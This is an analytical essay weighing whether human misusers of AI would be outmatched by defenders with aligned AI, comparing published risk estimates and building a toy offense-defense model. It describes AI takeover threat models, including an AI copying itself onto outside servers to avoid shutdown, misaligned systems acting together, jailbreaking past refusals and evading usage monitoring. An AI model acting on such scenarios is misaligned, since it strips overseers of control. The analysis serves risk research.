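# Whether human misusers of AI would be outmatched by defenders with equally capable aligned AI

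## Misuse, misalignment and how published estimates divide the risk

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means people deliberately using an AI system that obeys them to cause serious harm. Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Most writing about AI catastrophe sorts its scenarios into these two categories. They differ in intention, since a misaligned system can cause harm that nobody wanted. A terrorist who extracts a working recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot is misusing it. A system that copies itself onto outside servers so that its developer cannot switch it off is misaligned, even if the developer meant well.

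Many researchers who worry about AI catastrophe attribute most of the risk to misalignment, some of them partly because they expect human misusers to be outmatched. A person or group using AI to cause harm would face states and firms whose AI is about as good or better and reliably does what they ask. The strength of this argument depends on whether the two sides' AI is comparable, whether the defenders act in time, and how many adversaries they face at once. It also depends on how an author defines misuse and which disaster the author's percentages refer to, and published estimates differ on both more than is apparent from their headline numbers.

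The most a misuser could gain is a decisive advantage, which is enough superiority over all rivals to take and keep control against their resistance. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would give whoever commanded it a dominant strategic advantage over anyone without it. That advantage would be much smaller if several rival states also commanded such systems. A misuser can also do terrible damage without a decisive advantage. Someone who releases an engineered plague, for example, may kill millions without gaining control over anyone.

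Whether defenders can prevent that sort of damage depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Suppose an attack costs one million dollars. If a defender can reliably stop it for half a million, defense has the advantage. If stopping it takes a billion, a defender with a hundred times the attacker's budget still loses. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control the technology. Pattern-recognition software, for example, can spot an intruder on a network or help the intruder avoid notice.

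### Two kinds of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the word "misuse" covers two threats that have little in common. One is that actors who are now weak gain what he calls offense-dominant capabilities. His standard example is terrorists using AI to design biological weapons they could not design otherwise. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that seriously tried to make such weapons and failed. AI might supply the competence the cult lacked. Shlegeris does not regard this as a huge problem if the same AI helps vaccine makers and police as much as it helps the cult, so his definition of the threat already takes defense into account.

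The other threat is power concentration, in which AI gives already powerful people far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to overthrow the constitution from within, then keep the new regime in place with surveillance on a scale impossible today. The chief executive of an AI company might use its most advanced systems to become a dictator. Because these misusers may hold the best systems themselves, comparing a terrorist cell with a well-equipped state is of little use in assessing them.

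The remedies differ too. A developer can hamper the terrorist by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous knowledge from its training data. These steps do little to stop the executive, who can have the model retrained. Shlegeris quotes a commenter's point that such people "will be fully authorized to misuse them." To counter power concentration, he prefers security against insiders and transparency about what happens inside AI companies, which would make a tiny conspiracy harder to hide. He objects that people defend work on refusals as though it addressed misuse in general, when it addresses the kind he finds less worrying.

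One reply to him is that refusals have some use even against an executive. A plotter inside the company would probably need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the company can put checks on who gets access to it. This seems right if the plotter can't simply remove those checks. But the reply includes a concession that refusals do almost nothing about ordinary abuses of power, such as increased surveillance of dissidents.

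The line between the two kinds is also less clear than the examples suggest. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on AI risk and governance, notes that people treat bioweapons as a terrorist problem, although military programs have probably built most of the worst ones. "Weak" also covers a wide range of actors. 80,000 Hours (2026), introducing an interview on AI and biology, says that mid-tier actors, rather than amateurs, get the most dangerous boost. An author who calls the risk from misuse small could therefore have in mind a lone fanatic, a funded laboratory, or a government.

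### Takeover, mass death and a lost future

People in the field usually give their odds of disaster as a single number, "p(doom)." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. A more basic problem is that "doom" can mean at least three different outcomes.

In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in control and people cannot get it back. Thresholds for mass death range from a tenth of humanity to all of it. Permanent loss of a good future is the broadest of the three outcomes, since it includes both extinction and a world in which billions of people live under a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. A takeover and mass death can each happen without the other, since AI systems could take control and leave most people alive, or a war could kill most people without putting AI systems in control.

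A 2026 exchange under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a poll discussed below, shows the size of the gap.

Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that, in expectation, about half of the people now living would die after a takeover, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about one in four. Multiplying that chance by the 35% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction by way of takeover. The 35% itself is not comparable with someone else's estimate of extinction from an engineered plague, because it is the chance that AI takes control, which some or all people might survive.

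Paul Christiano, who in 2023 was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, published separate guesses for several bad outcomes from AI. He put 22% on AI takeover, made up of 15% that the systems humans build take over and 7% that those systems do not, but go on to build smarter ones that do. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of that 20%, and non-takeover causes such as more destructive war or terrorism accounted for the other 9. He put 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. That total adds the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass death, and 15% for messing up in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

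In the estimates Christiano gave on a single day, AI takeover's share of the risk depends on the outcome being measured. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points he assigned to most people dying, a little over half, and 22 of the 46 points he assigned to a ruined future, a little under half. Comparing his 22% and 9% figures puts the share at about 70%, but that comparison is inconsistent because the 22% counts takeovers and the 9% counts deaths.

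The remainder is not all misuse either. The 9% could include wars that break out because the world is changing too fast, whether or not anyone uses an AI system against an enemy. The 15% includes permanent dystopia, which could well be power concentration in Shlegeris's sense. Both figures include some misuse, but a reader can't work out how much from Christiano's numbers.

### Four allocations

Besides Christiano's, three other published estimates divide the probability of AI catastrophe among causes that include both misaligned AI and something close to misuse.

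In a post on *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that appears to date from early 2026, Larsen asked how much existential risk would disappear if humanity became completely robust to biological attack. Larsen put the likelihood of AI takeover at about 70% and attributed about 8% to existential risk from biological attacks by AI systems. A follow-up comment, apparently Larsen's own, added guesses of about 1% for biological risk mediated by humans and 2% for risk from AI systems that trail the leading ones.

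The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a reply to the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. It puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 2.6% from misaligned AI and about 8% from other AI-related causes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the risk nearly evenly between the two categories. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

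| Allocation | Misaligned AI | Other AI-related causes | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 9% | AI takeover; most humans dying for non-takeover reasons, as a result of building AI or soon after |
| Larsen, apparently early 2026 | About 70%, including most of the 8% that runs through biology | About 1% | AI takeover; existential risk from biology mediated by humans, with no figure for other kinds of misuse |
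| *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2.6% | About 8% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone; extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in other ways in the near future |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 2023 | 5.7% | 6.0% | Unrecoverable catastrophe with and without loss of control over AI, assuming AGI by 2070 |

Much of the apparent disagreement about misuse in the table's two middle columns is about what to count. Christiano's 9% counts only outcomes in which most people die, while the 8% in the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares can include a world where everyone lives under permanent tyranny. The contest figures assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so anyone who doubts that would need to scale them down before comparing them with an unconditional estimate. Larsen's 1% covers only biology and leaves out, for example, a coup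 by an AI company's chief executive, so 70 to 1 is not Larsen's ratio of misalignment to misuse.

### What the numbers rest on

Christiano gave no reason for the split. He called the figures best guesses with no calibrated model behind them, asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures," and said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job. One commenter, whose own numbers were mostly similar, was more skeptical of existential catastrophe without takeover, arguing that the world is "really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort. This offers some reason for the split, since a misaligned AI system might supply the sustained effort, whereas few wars or terrorist campaigns aim to ruin the whole future. But the commenter made the argument in only one sentence, and it does not cover a ruler who spends decades pursuing permanent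 power.

Larsen shows far more of the working, nearly all of it for the risk from misaligned AI. Misaligned systems might try to take over early, before any AI outperforms the top human experts in every field. Larsen guessed that ruling out these early attempts would remove about a quarter of the risk. If systems do try early, Larsen gives about a one-third probability to their using a bioweapon, which is higher than for political manipulation, robot uprisings or nanotechnology. Multiplying a quarter by a third and by the 70% risk gives about 6%. Larsen then raised the estimate to 8% to include later, more capable systems that also use bioweapons.

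The 8% estimate is fragile for reasons that have little to do with biology. It depends on early AI systems being unable to build smarter successors that share their aims, since a system that could would have less reason to rush. One commenter supposed that humans spend 3% of their resources on alignment while a misaligned AI could spend up to 50%. Under an assumed distribution of the problem's difficulty, the AI would then succeed in about 60% of the cases where humans had failed, and the commenter thought the 8% might fall to 2% or 3%. According to another reply, an AI would find it easier to win political trust than to build a bioweapon and survive the aftermath. The 1% estimate for humans, which is the figure relevant to misuse, came with no calculation, and its author reported not feeling confident in it.

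The essay against Yudkowsky and Soares has the same lopsidedness. Its 2.6% is a product of five steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having gone badly:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents at all;
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them;
- a 30% chance that more sophisticated alignment methods fail as well;
- a 40% chance that no alarming near miss leads people to shut the project down;
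- an 80% chance that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 2.6%. A reader who rejects the figure can see which step to dispute, and raising both alignment-failure steps from 30% to 60% would quadruple the result. The 8% for other routes comes without a similar breakdown. The essay endorses the philosopher William MacAskill's view that human coups and concentration of power belong among the existential-level challenges. These may account for some of the 8%, but that doesn't explain why the figure should be three times the risk from misalignment.

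Only the contest essay uses the same method to estimate both halves of the risk. It starts with a 26% chance of some AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and a model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It then sorts possible scenarios by how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each type of scenario, it estimates how often a catastrophe involves losing control of the AI and how often humanity could recover.

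Catastrophes without loss of control are more likely than those in which people lose control, at 16.9% against 9.1%. But about 36% of the former are unrecoverable, compared with about 63% of the latter, so the probabilities of an unrecoverable catastrophe are close, at 6.0% without loss of control and 5.7% with it. A single p(doom) would hide this distinction. Someone who cares about any catastrophe should worry more about the cases without loss of control, while someone who cares only about unrecoverable ones has no strong reason to prioritize either kind.

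Unlike the other three allocations, the essay also directly considers the role of defenders. It argues that AI still under human control would help people defend against an engineered pandemic, but would give the attacker a much larger advantage. That judgment raises the 6.0% estimate, and a reader who thinks defense is easier would lower it. In the comments, a critic objected that ordinary biosecurity measures should also work against AI-designed pandemics, and a reply from the essay's side admitted that it had relied on published literature when it could have used interviews with researchers. The essay's explicit method therefore still depends on judgment for its inputs. Its category "without loss of control" is also broader than misuse, since it includes nuclear war and the accidental release of a pathogen.

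### Estimates from 2026

More recent work has better samples and clearer questions, but most of it does not divide the total risk between misuse and misalignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, taken in May and June, of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records on past forecasting questions) and members of the public. The median expert put the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Terrorists, a war or a misaligned system could cause such a catastrophe, and the percentages do not separate these causes.

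The same survey comes closer to a breakdown by cause in its question about much smaller events, those that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate human weaponization of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But misuse in this report's sense is spread over at least three of these categories, since most cyberattacks are deliberate and so is much of what armies do with AI. The low rank of deliberate weaponization therefore doesn't show that experts rate misuse low.

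The survey also covers democratic decline, which death counts don't measure. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

Personal estimates can obscure how much of the risk comes from misuse. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, from 2026, multiplies through a list of claims to reach 42.22%, then gives 60% weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% by 2050, which lowers the total to 17.42%. Misuse could enter the calculation at the claim that once people solve alignment, "we'll enjoy peace." The essay raises the question of whose values an aligned superintelligence would serve but leaves it to a later post, and assumes that such a system would vastly improve life for most of humanity. The 17.42% therefore includes very little risk of catastrophe from an aligned superintelligence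 that serves harmful values.

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tree for locating disagreements, where people enter their own probabilities and see which ones affect the total most. Users must choose the event, the timeframe, and whether they are reporting their own model or a view adjusted for what others think. A percentage alone leaves all of these unclear. The tree then separates worlds with one dangerous AI from worlds with several, and divides the single-AI worlds by whether the AI expects the harm it causes. The basic branches do not cover whether a person ordered the harm.

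Within biology, at least, some writers divide the risk by actor. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part II* holds that a disaster that kills a substantial fraction of humanity is much more likely to come from deliberate misuse than from a well-intentioned accident. It treats AI systems as a separate kind of bad actor that might come to outweigh all the human sources of risk. Larsen's guesses of 8% and 1% are consistent with this view.

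The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, again with no division by cause. When asked where to direct effort, however, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, while the group leaned slightly toward less work on misaligned AI. Critics in the comments pointed out that the organizers had invited people from one intellectual circle and had highlighted memos that favored work on human takeover. Respondents may also have wanted more work on human takeover because it is neglected, not because they thought it the more likely catastrophe.

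One respondent gave a reason for treating two kinds of misuse differently. This person wrote that AI-enabled bioterrorism is the risk "most likely to be handled in the near term by natsec" (the national security agencies), whereas the risk of an authoritarian state is more likely to come from those agencies.

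## The case that human misusers would be outmatched

The respondent who expected national security agencies to handle AI-enabled bioterrorism assumed that the agencies would outmatch the terrorists. Several people have argued for that assumption at more length. They disagree about much else, including whether misaligned AI is dangerous at all, and give different reasons for expecting the defenders to prevail.

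### Why defenders might have the stronger AI

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument briefly in an interview with The Hub (2023). When the interviewer suggested that powerful AI would help people who want to do horrible things, LeCun replied that this has been a legitimate worry for as long as people have had tools, and that societies have always had countermeasures. If bad actors get powerful AI, he expected their opponents to have something stronger, because well-meaning people outnumber them and have more money. As an example, he said that social media companies use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda.

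The social media example supports a weaker claim than the general one. A social media company owns the platform it defends, can delete a post after it appears, and can tolerate some posts slipping through, while a government facing an engineered plague has none of these advantages.

LeCun is also a critic of the AI safety community. He argued in Toronto that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and he expects people to build machines with no desire to dominate anyone. Since he thinks both misuse and misalignment are manageable, his reasoning alone doesn't explain why someone would worry about misalignment but not misuse. Someone with that view needs a further claim about what is different when the AI itself is the adversary.

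One of LeCun's opponents in the debate, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, asked The Hub to imagine giving a mass shooter a superintelligent AI that always obeys its owner. He said many such people would tell it to kill as many people as possible. LeCun's answer depends entirely on what AI the police have, which Tegmark's example leaves out. Sam Altman gave a similar answer when OpenAI launched in 2015. He said that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected many AI systems to work the same way to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this far more likely than a world with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

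Numbers and money matter because they buy compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. If a terrorist group and a government have the same model, the government can run many more copies and let each work on a problem for longer. TIME reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used this point in July 2024 to defend releasing models that anyone can download. He wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors who have less. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he adds that the defenders will sometimes have more advanced models too.

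Meta's business depends on distributing AI widely, so the company has a stake in this conclusion. But Zuckerberg does not treat the defenders' lead as automatic. He proposes that AI companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. He is less confident about biology than about hacking because there are few precedents, and for biology he puts more weight on controlling physical materials.

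Developers can also keep their best models to themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide for people choosing careers, says rogue states and terrorists are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. But the guide adds that attackers might jailbreak a model (find prompts that get past its safety restrictions), steal one, or use one that its developer has released for download.

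80,000 Hours doesn't conclude that misuse is a minor problem. Much of its concern is about the states that would control these AI systems, and it puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at one in three. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of the AI researchers who answered the question had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe from an AI with badly set goals was not among the five scenarios that worried the most respondents. Respondents could be concerned about a scenario because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, so the survey doesn't measure how probable they think misuse is. But it suggests that AI researchers in general don't rank badly set goals above misuse as a worry, as people who work on AI catastrophe commonly do.

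Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in an online discussion that it was possible but unlikely that a person with a fairly weak AI would end civilization before anyone had built a system able to do it by itself. He reasoned that most people don't want to destroy civilization, so before someone who does gets an AI that could do it on command, someone else will have an even stronger AI that could do it "on its own." As evidence, he said that around a hundred actors have been able to destroy the world with nuclear or biological weapons for decades, and none of them has wanted to. His argument assumes that AI will go from dangerous to overwhelming in less than several decades, though not necessarily suddenly.

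Kokotajlo rates this kind of misuse as less likely to end civilization because he expects a worse danger to arrive first. His argument doesn't depend on the stronger AI protecting people, whereas LeCun and Zuckerberg's does. Only LeCun's version is reassuring, but an author who discounts misuse because "someone else will have better AI" could mean either one.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High Order Bit for AI Risk* predicts that AI short of AGI will be capable of meaningful harm through deliberate misuse significantly before full AGI can cause such harm through misalignment. This looks like the opposite of the previous forecast about timing, but both could be right, since "meaningful harm" can fall far short of the end of civilization. There might be years of serious AI-assisted attacks, none of them close to fatal for humanity, before a misaligned system could take over.

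### Relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes the argument most fully in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. With its present technology and weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state because other countries are so much stronger. Barak infers that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power.

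Barak then assumes, as a first approximation, that intelligence can be measured in compute. The world's compute goes to attackers, defenders, and neutral commercial uses. Society now keeps order by spending far more on policing, defense and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states can spend. AI will multiply what both sides can do with their resources, and if the multipliers are similar, the present order should survive. Barak grants that they could differ, so a ratio of defense to attack that is safe now might not be safe later, but he argues that the attackers' multiplier is finite.

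He also doubts that attackers usually fail for lack of intelligence. Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, all succeeded on the day, and in each case more intelligence might have helped the defenders most. Better foresight might even have led the attackers not to attack, since such attacks more often than not failed to advance their objectives. His argument seems right for attackers who want something a government could deny them. It applies less well to Aum Shinrikyo, which seems to have failed for lack of competence.

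*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay Barak published in July 2026, contrasts real conflicts with ordinary game theory, in which both players know all the available moves and can calculate as much as they like. In a real conflict, a player with a large intelligence advantage could predict the opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent doesn't know exist. Barak thinks this can make many settings favor the defender if intelligence scales with compute, and if good actors have far more compute than bad ones and use it wisely.

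Some researchers who worry about misaligned AI agree with part of this. Shlegeris's colleague Greenblatt commented on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that misuse by ordinary customers of an AI company is "a tiny fraction of risk from powerful AI." He added that he does worry about humans using AI for bad ends, but not through access that any member of the public can buy. He doesn't argue for this estimate in detail in the comment, and it doesn't cover people who run AI companies or governments.

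### The premises

Taken together, these statements support an argument with three main premises. No one quoted above sets them out as a list, so the wording here is a reconstruction:

1. Parity: the defenders' AI is at least roughly as capable as the misusers' AI.
2. Mobilization: the defenders are willing and able to put enough of their AI and other resources into defense, early enough to matter.
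3. Isolation: misusers are few and weak compared with the defenders, and they don't act together as one large body.

The conclusion is that no misuser will gain a decisive advantage.

The argument's supporters expect more than rough parity. LeCun says that the good people's AI will be more powerful. Barak, replying to a critic in the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, said he had in mind hostile systems that the others completely dominate, as the United States dominates North Korea in nuclear weapons, and not the much closer balance between the United States and Russia. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from defenders having a greater quantity of AI, while the parity premise covers only its quality. Two coalitions with equally good AI and equal compute would satisfy that premise, but neither would have much reason to feel reassured by the argument.

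Mobilization has the least support of the three. Barak points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments acted quickly and enforced harsh restrictions on their own citizens. But in his 2026 essay he also explains that so much software is insecure because a flaw costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then others often bear the cost. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford a full-time security staff. He expects AI agents to make security work cheap enough for even small organizations, which would remove some practical obstacles without changing who pays for a flaw. In the 2025 piece, he argues for always devoting a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to safety research, monitoring and mitigation, a rule worth having only if defenders might otherwise devote too little.

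Barak gives a reason to think that modest spending could accomplish a lot. An attacker can keep rephrasing a dangerous request until the model fails to refuse it, but if the company also monitors for suspicious use, the attacker has to escape notice on every attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query, independently of the others. Someone who needs 100 such queries would have about a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would willingly risk a refusal but not the exposure of the whole plan. This monitoring stops working once the attacker has a copy of the model on private hardware.

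The claim that misusers would be isolated rests mostly on the observation that few people want mass destruction. The restraint of Kokotajlo's hundred or so actors with nuclear or biological weapons is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show that defenders would defeat someone who did attack. If AI raises the number of capable actors from a hundred to a million, the restraint of the hundred is also little evidence of how the least restrained of the million would behave.

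### Two further assumptions

Besides the three premises, the argument assumes that defenders with greater resources can win when both sides' AI is equally capable. Defenders could have equally good AI, use it promptly, and face only one small group, and still lose if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Barak is unusual in stating this assumption. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, also from 2025, he says that the world can handle some "bad AIs" on two conditions, one of which is that people do the work needed to tilt the offense-defense balance toward the defender.

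Whether people can do that work probably depends on the type of attack, and a single technology that strongly favors offense would be enough to defeat the general claim. Cryptography is an extremely favorable case for defenders. Barak notes that making an encryption key somewhat longer can exponentially increase the computation an attacker needs, and he calls this lucky. The 2026 essay argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity overall, because easier coding lets developers fix flaws without giving up new features, and AI may eventually make it practical to prove that widely used programs are correct. It also warns that attackers may adopt AI sooner. For biological weapons, Barak has "less of a clear sense" of the balance, and he treats refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for better defenses. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* finds the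 overall balance uncertain, so an existential threat could remain even if people solved alignment.

The argument also assumes that the defenders' AI is aligned. LeCun doesn't say this in his reply about bad actors, presumably because he expects people to build machines that are subservient to them. Barak makes it explicit in his other condition in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, which is that the vast majority of inference compute, the computing power that runs AI models after training, goes to systems that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors. He expects this to happen for commercial and cultural reasons, because obedient systems make useful tools.

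Holden Karnofsky, who was director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, describes a similar hope in *Success without dignity*. If aligning roughly human-level AI turns out to be easy and inexpensive, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Karnofsky adds that it could also be extremely hard. In that case, a government could own nearly all the world's AI but be able to safely use very little of it for defense.

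But solving alignment also helps attackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They see the two risks as in tension, though they think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse. A terrorist, like a police force, needs an AI that follows instructions. If nobody can align powerful AI, the terrorist's system is unreliable too, and misuse is no longer the main danger. The outmatching argument is about a world where alignment mostly works and both sides benefit from it, which makes the defenders' larger resources and the offense-defense balance more important.

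### What changes when the AI is the adversary

Researchers who consider misalignment a greater risk than misuse need to explain why the defenders' advantages would not also protect people from misaligned AI. A misaligned system might become far more capable than any other, so defenders would no longer have equally capable AI. Or many systems might be misaligned, including those the defenders were relying on.

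In an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long report on power-seeking AI, a reviewer objected that predictions of AI takeover tend to presuppose one dominant system, since otherwise a misaligned AI would face the same kind of opposition as a badly behaved human. Carlsmith suggested a possibility that doesn't require a dominant system. Unless developers have an alignment method that is competitive and works at scale, misaligned systems in general may be much more capable than humans who cooperate only as well as people realistically do and use whatever tools they can still control.

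When a terrorist group misuses a powerful model, the government's own models still work, but if a widely used model turns out to be misaligned, the government loses part of its defense and the adversary may gain those same systems. So if the alignment assumption fails, the isolation premise can fail too. This also affects mobilization, because defenders who can't tell which of their systems are trustworthy may have to switch off many that are.

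Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even without superintelligence, AI systems could defeat the combined forces of the entire world if they had human-like skills, were trying to disempower humanity, and were about as numerous as humans or more so. No terrorist group is anywhere near that large. He deliberately leaves aside why the AI systems would attack. Their numbers matter only if enough of them are hostile and act together. The most common reason for expecting this is correlated misalignment, which a commenter on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* thinks could arise because the systems are copies of one model or come from similar training.

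A single hostile system could also end parity. Zuckerberg accepts that an AI improving its own efficiency might in theory get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It might then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using only a small part of the world's compute. He answers that several companies might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that people should direct the significant majority of the world's intelligence toward their own goals. A human misuser who commanded such a system would have the same advantage.

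### A toy model

The model below uses arithmetic to illustrate how much each premise contributes. None of its numbers are estimates.

Let D stand for the defenders' total resources and A for the attackers', in the same units. These could be units of compute, as in Barak's simplification. Let w be the share of their resources that the defenders mobilize, and q the capability of their AI relative to the attackers' AI. Finally, let k be the attackers' cost advantage, meaning how many units of equally capable defense it takes to stop one unit of attack. Defense holds when

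w · q · D > k · A

The left side is the defense that actually gets used, adjusted for quality, and the right side is the amount needed.

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, of which a group of misusers controls 1 and everyone else controls 99. The defenders mobilize a tenth of what they have, so w is 0.1, and the two sides' AI is equally good, so q is 1. The left side comes to 0.1 × 1 × 99, or 9.9. The misusers need k to be above 9.9 to win, which means attacking would have to take about a tenth of the resources that defending takes.

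Even in this favorable form of the outmatching argument, the defenders' 99 to 1 advantage in resources can shrink to about 10 to 1 in practice, because most of their resources are in use elsewhere. If they mobilize only a hundredth of their resources, the threshold falls to 0.99, and the misusers can win even if attacking takes as many resources as defending.

Now suppose 95 of the 100 units consist of misaligned AI systems that act together. The other 5 units all defend, so w is 1, and capability is again equal. Defense holds only if 5 exceeds 95 times k, so k must be below about 0.05, and each unit of defense would have to cancel about 19 units of attack.

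| Case | A | D | w | q | Defense holds if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of misusers | 1 | 99 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| The same group, with slower or more reluctant defenders | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The same group, with AI that gets 100 times as much out of each unit | 1 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | About 0.1 |
| Misaligned systems acting together | 95 | 5 | 1 | 1 | About 0.05 |

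The threshold falls by a factor of nearly 200 between the first case and the last, even though the defenders go from using a tenth of their resources to using all of them. The misaligned systems in the last case are no smarter than the defenders' AI. They win through greater numbers, because the 94 units that switched sides are both subtracted from the defenders' total and added to the attackers'.

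The third case corresponds to Zuckerberg's concession. With full mobilization, the threshold in this case would rise to 0.99, so one unit of resources with a hundredfold efficiency advantage would roughly equal the other 99 combined. Parity matters as much as numbers in this model, since dividing q by 100 has the same effect as dividing D by 100.

The calculation adds up all 95 units because it assumes the misaligned systems share an aim. If they had incompatible aims, they would use some of those units to fight one another, and those units would not belong in A. For the same reason, a hundred terrorist groups with a hundredth of a unit each don't amount to one attacker with a whole unit unless they cooperate.

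In this model, an attacker needs a little over 9 of the 100 units to win if defenders mobilize a tenth of their resources and neither side has an advantage in cost or capability. A terrorist cell will not have 9% of the world's resources, but a large state might, and the leader of a large AI company could conceivably have that share of the world's compute.

### Taking control and causing destruction

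The inequality fits a contest for control reasonably well. Someone who wants to rule has to overcome organized resistance and keep overcoming it, so the total strength of the two sides matters. The contest usually takes time, so defenders can recover from early defeats and raise w if they see that they are losing. An attacker with 1% of the resources should therefore normally lose, unless it has a very large advantage of some other kind.

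The argument that misusers would be outmatched applies poorly to a single destructive act. A person who releases a pathogen only has to get past the particular safeguards in the way, not overcome the defenders' combined resources, and doesn't have to keep control of anything afterward. The defenders must spread their resources over every kind of attack they can think of, and may get no chance to respond until people are already sick. North Korea, for example, has no prospect of conquering the world, yet its 50 bombs could kill millions of people despite the strength of its rivals.

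Repeated attempts widen the gap. If defenses stop 99% of attacks, and people who don't know of one another make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Stopping 99% of attacks by scattered and tiny opponents would amount to complete victory in a contest for control, but it would be a disaster if each successful attack killed a million people.

Barak gives a partial answer in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He suggests that the effort an attack requires may grow faster than its size, so that killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. He expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as effort increases, and thinks that killing everyone would remain extremely hard even if AI shifted the balance toward attackers. In the toy model, k would then be large for small attacks and shrink as the attacker's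 aim became more ambitious.

This describes bombs and guns reasonably well, since each additional victim takes additional work. But a contagious pathogen spreads after its release without further effort from the attacker. Barak's curve may still level off before extinction, since some people would be isolated, immune or well protected. But an attacker might not need many more resources to cause a hundred million deaths than to cause a thousand, and many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI use thresholds in or not far above that range.

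## The reply that aligned defenders would also check misaligned AI

A rogue AI would appear in a world full of other AI systems, many of them working for governments and companies that want to stay in charge. If those systems can keep a terrorist group or a hostile state in check, perhaps they can do the same to a rogue AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, put this objection to Carlsmith as a reviewer. Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) includes Carlsmith's answers after each objection.

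*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the report under review, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power. The report divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith and the reviewer both gave probabilities.

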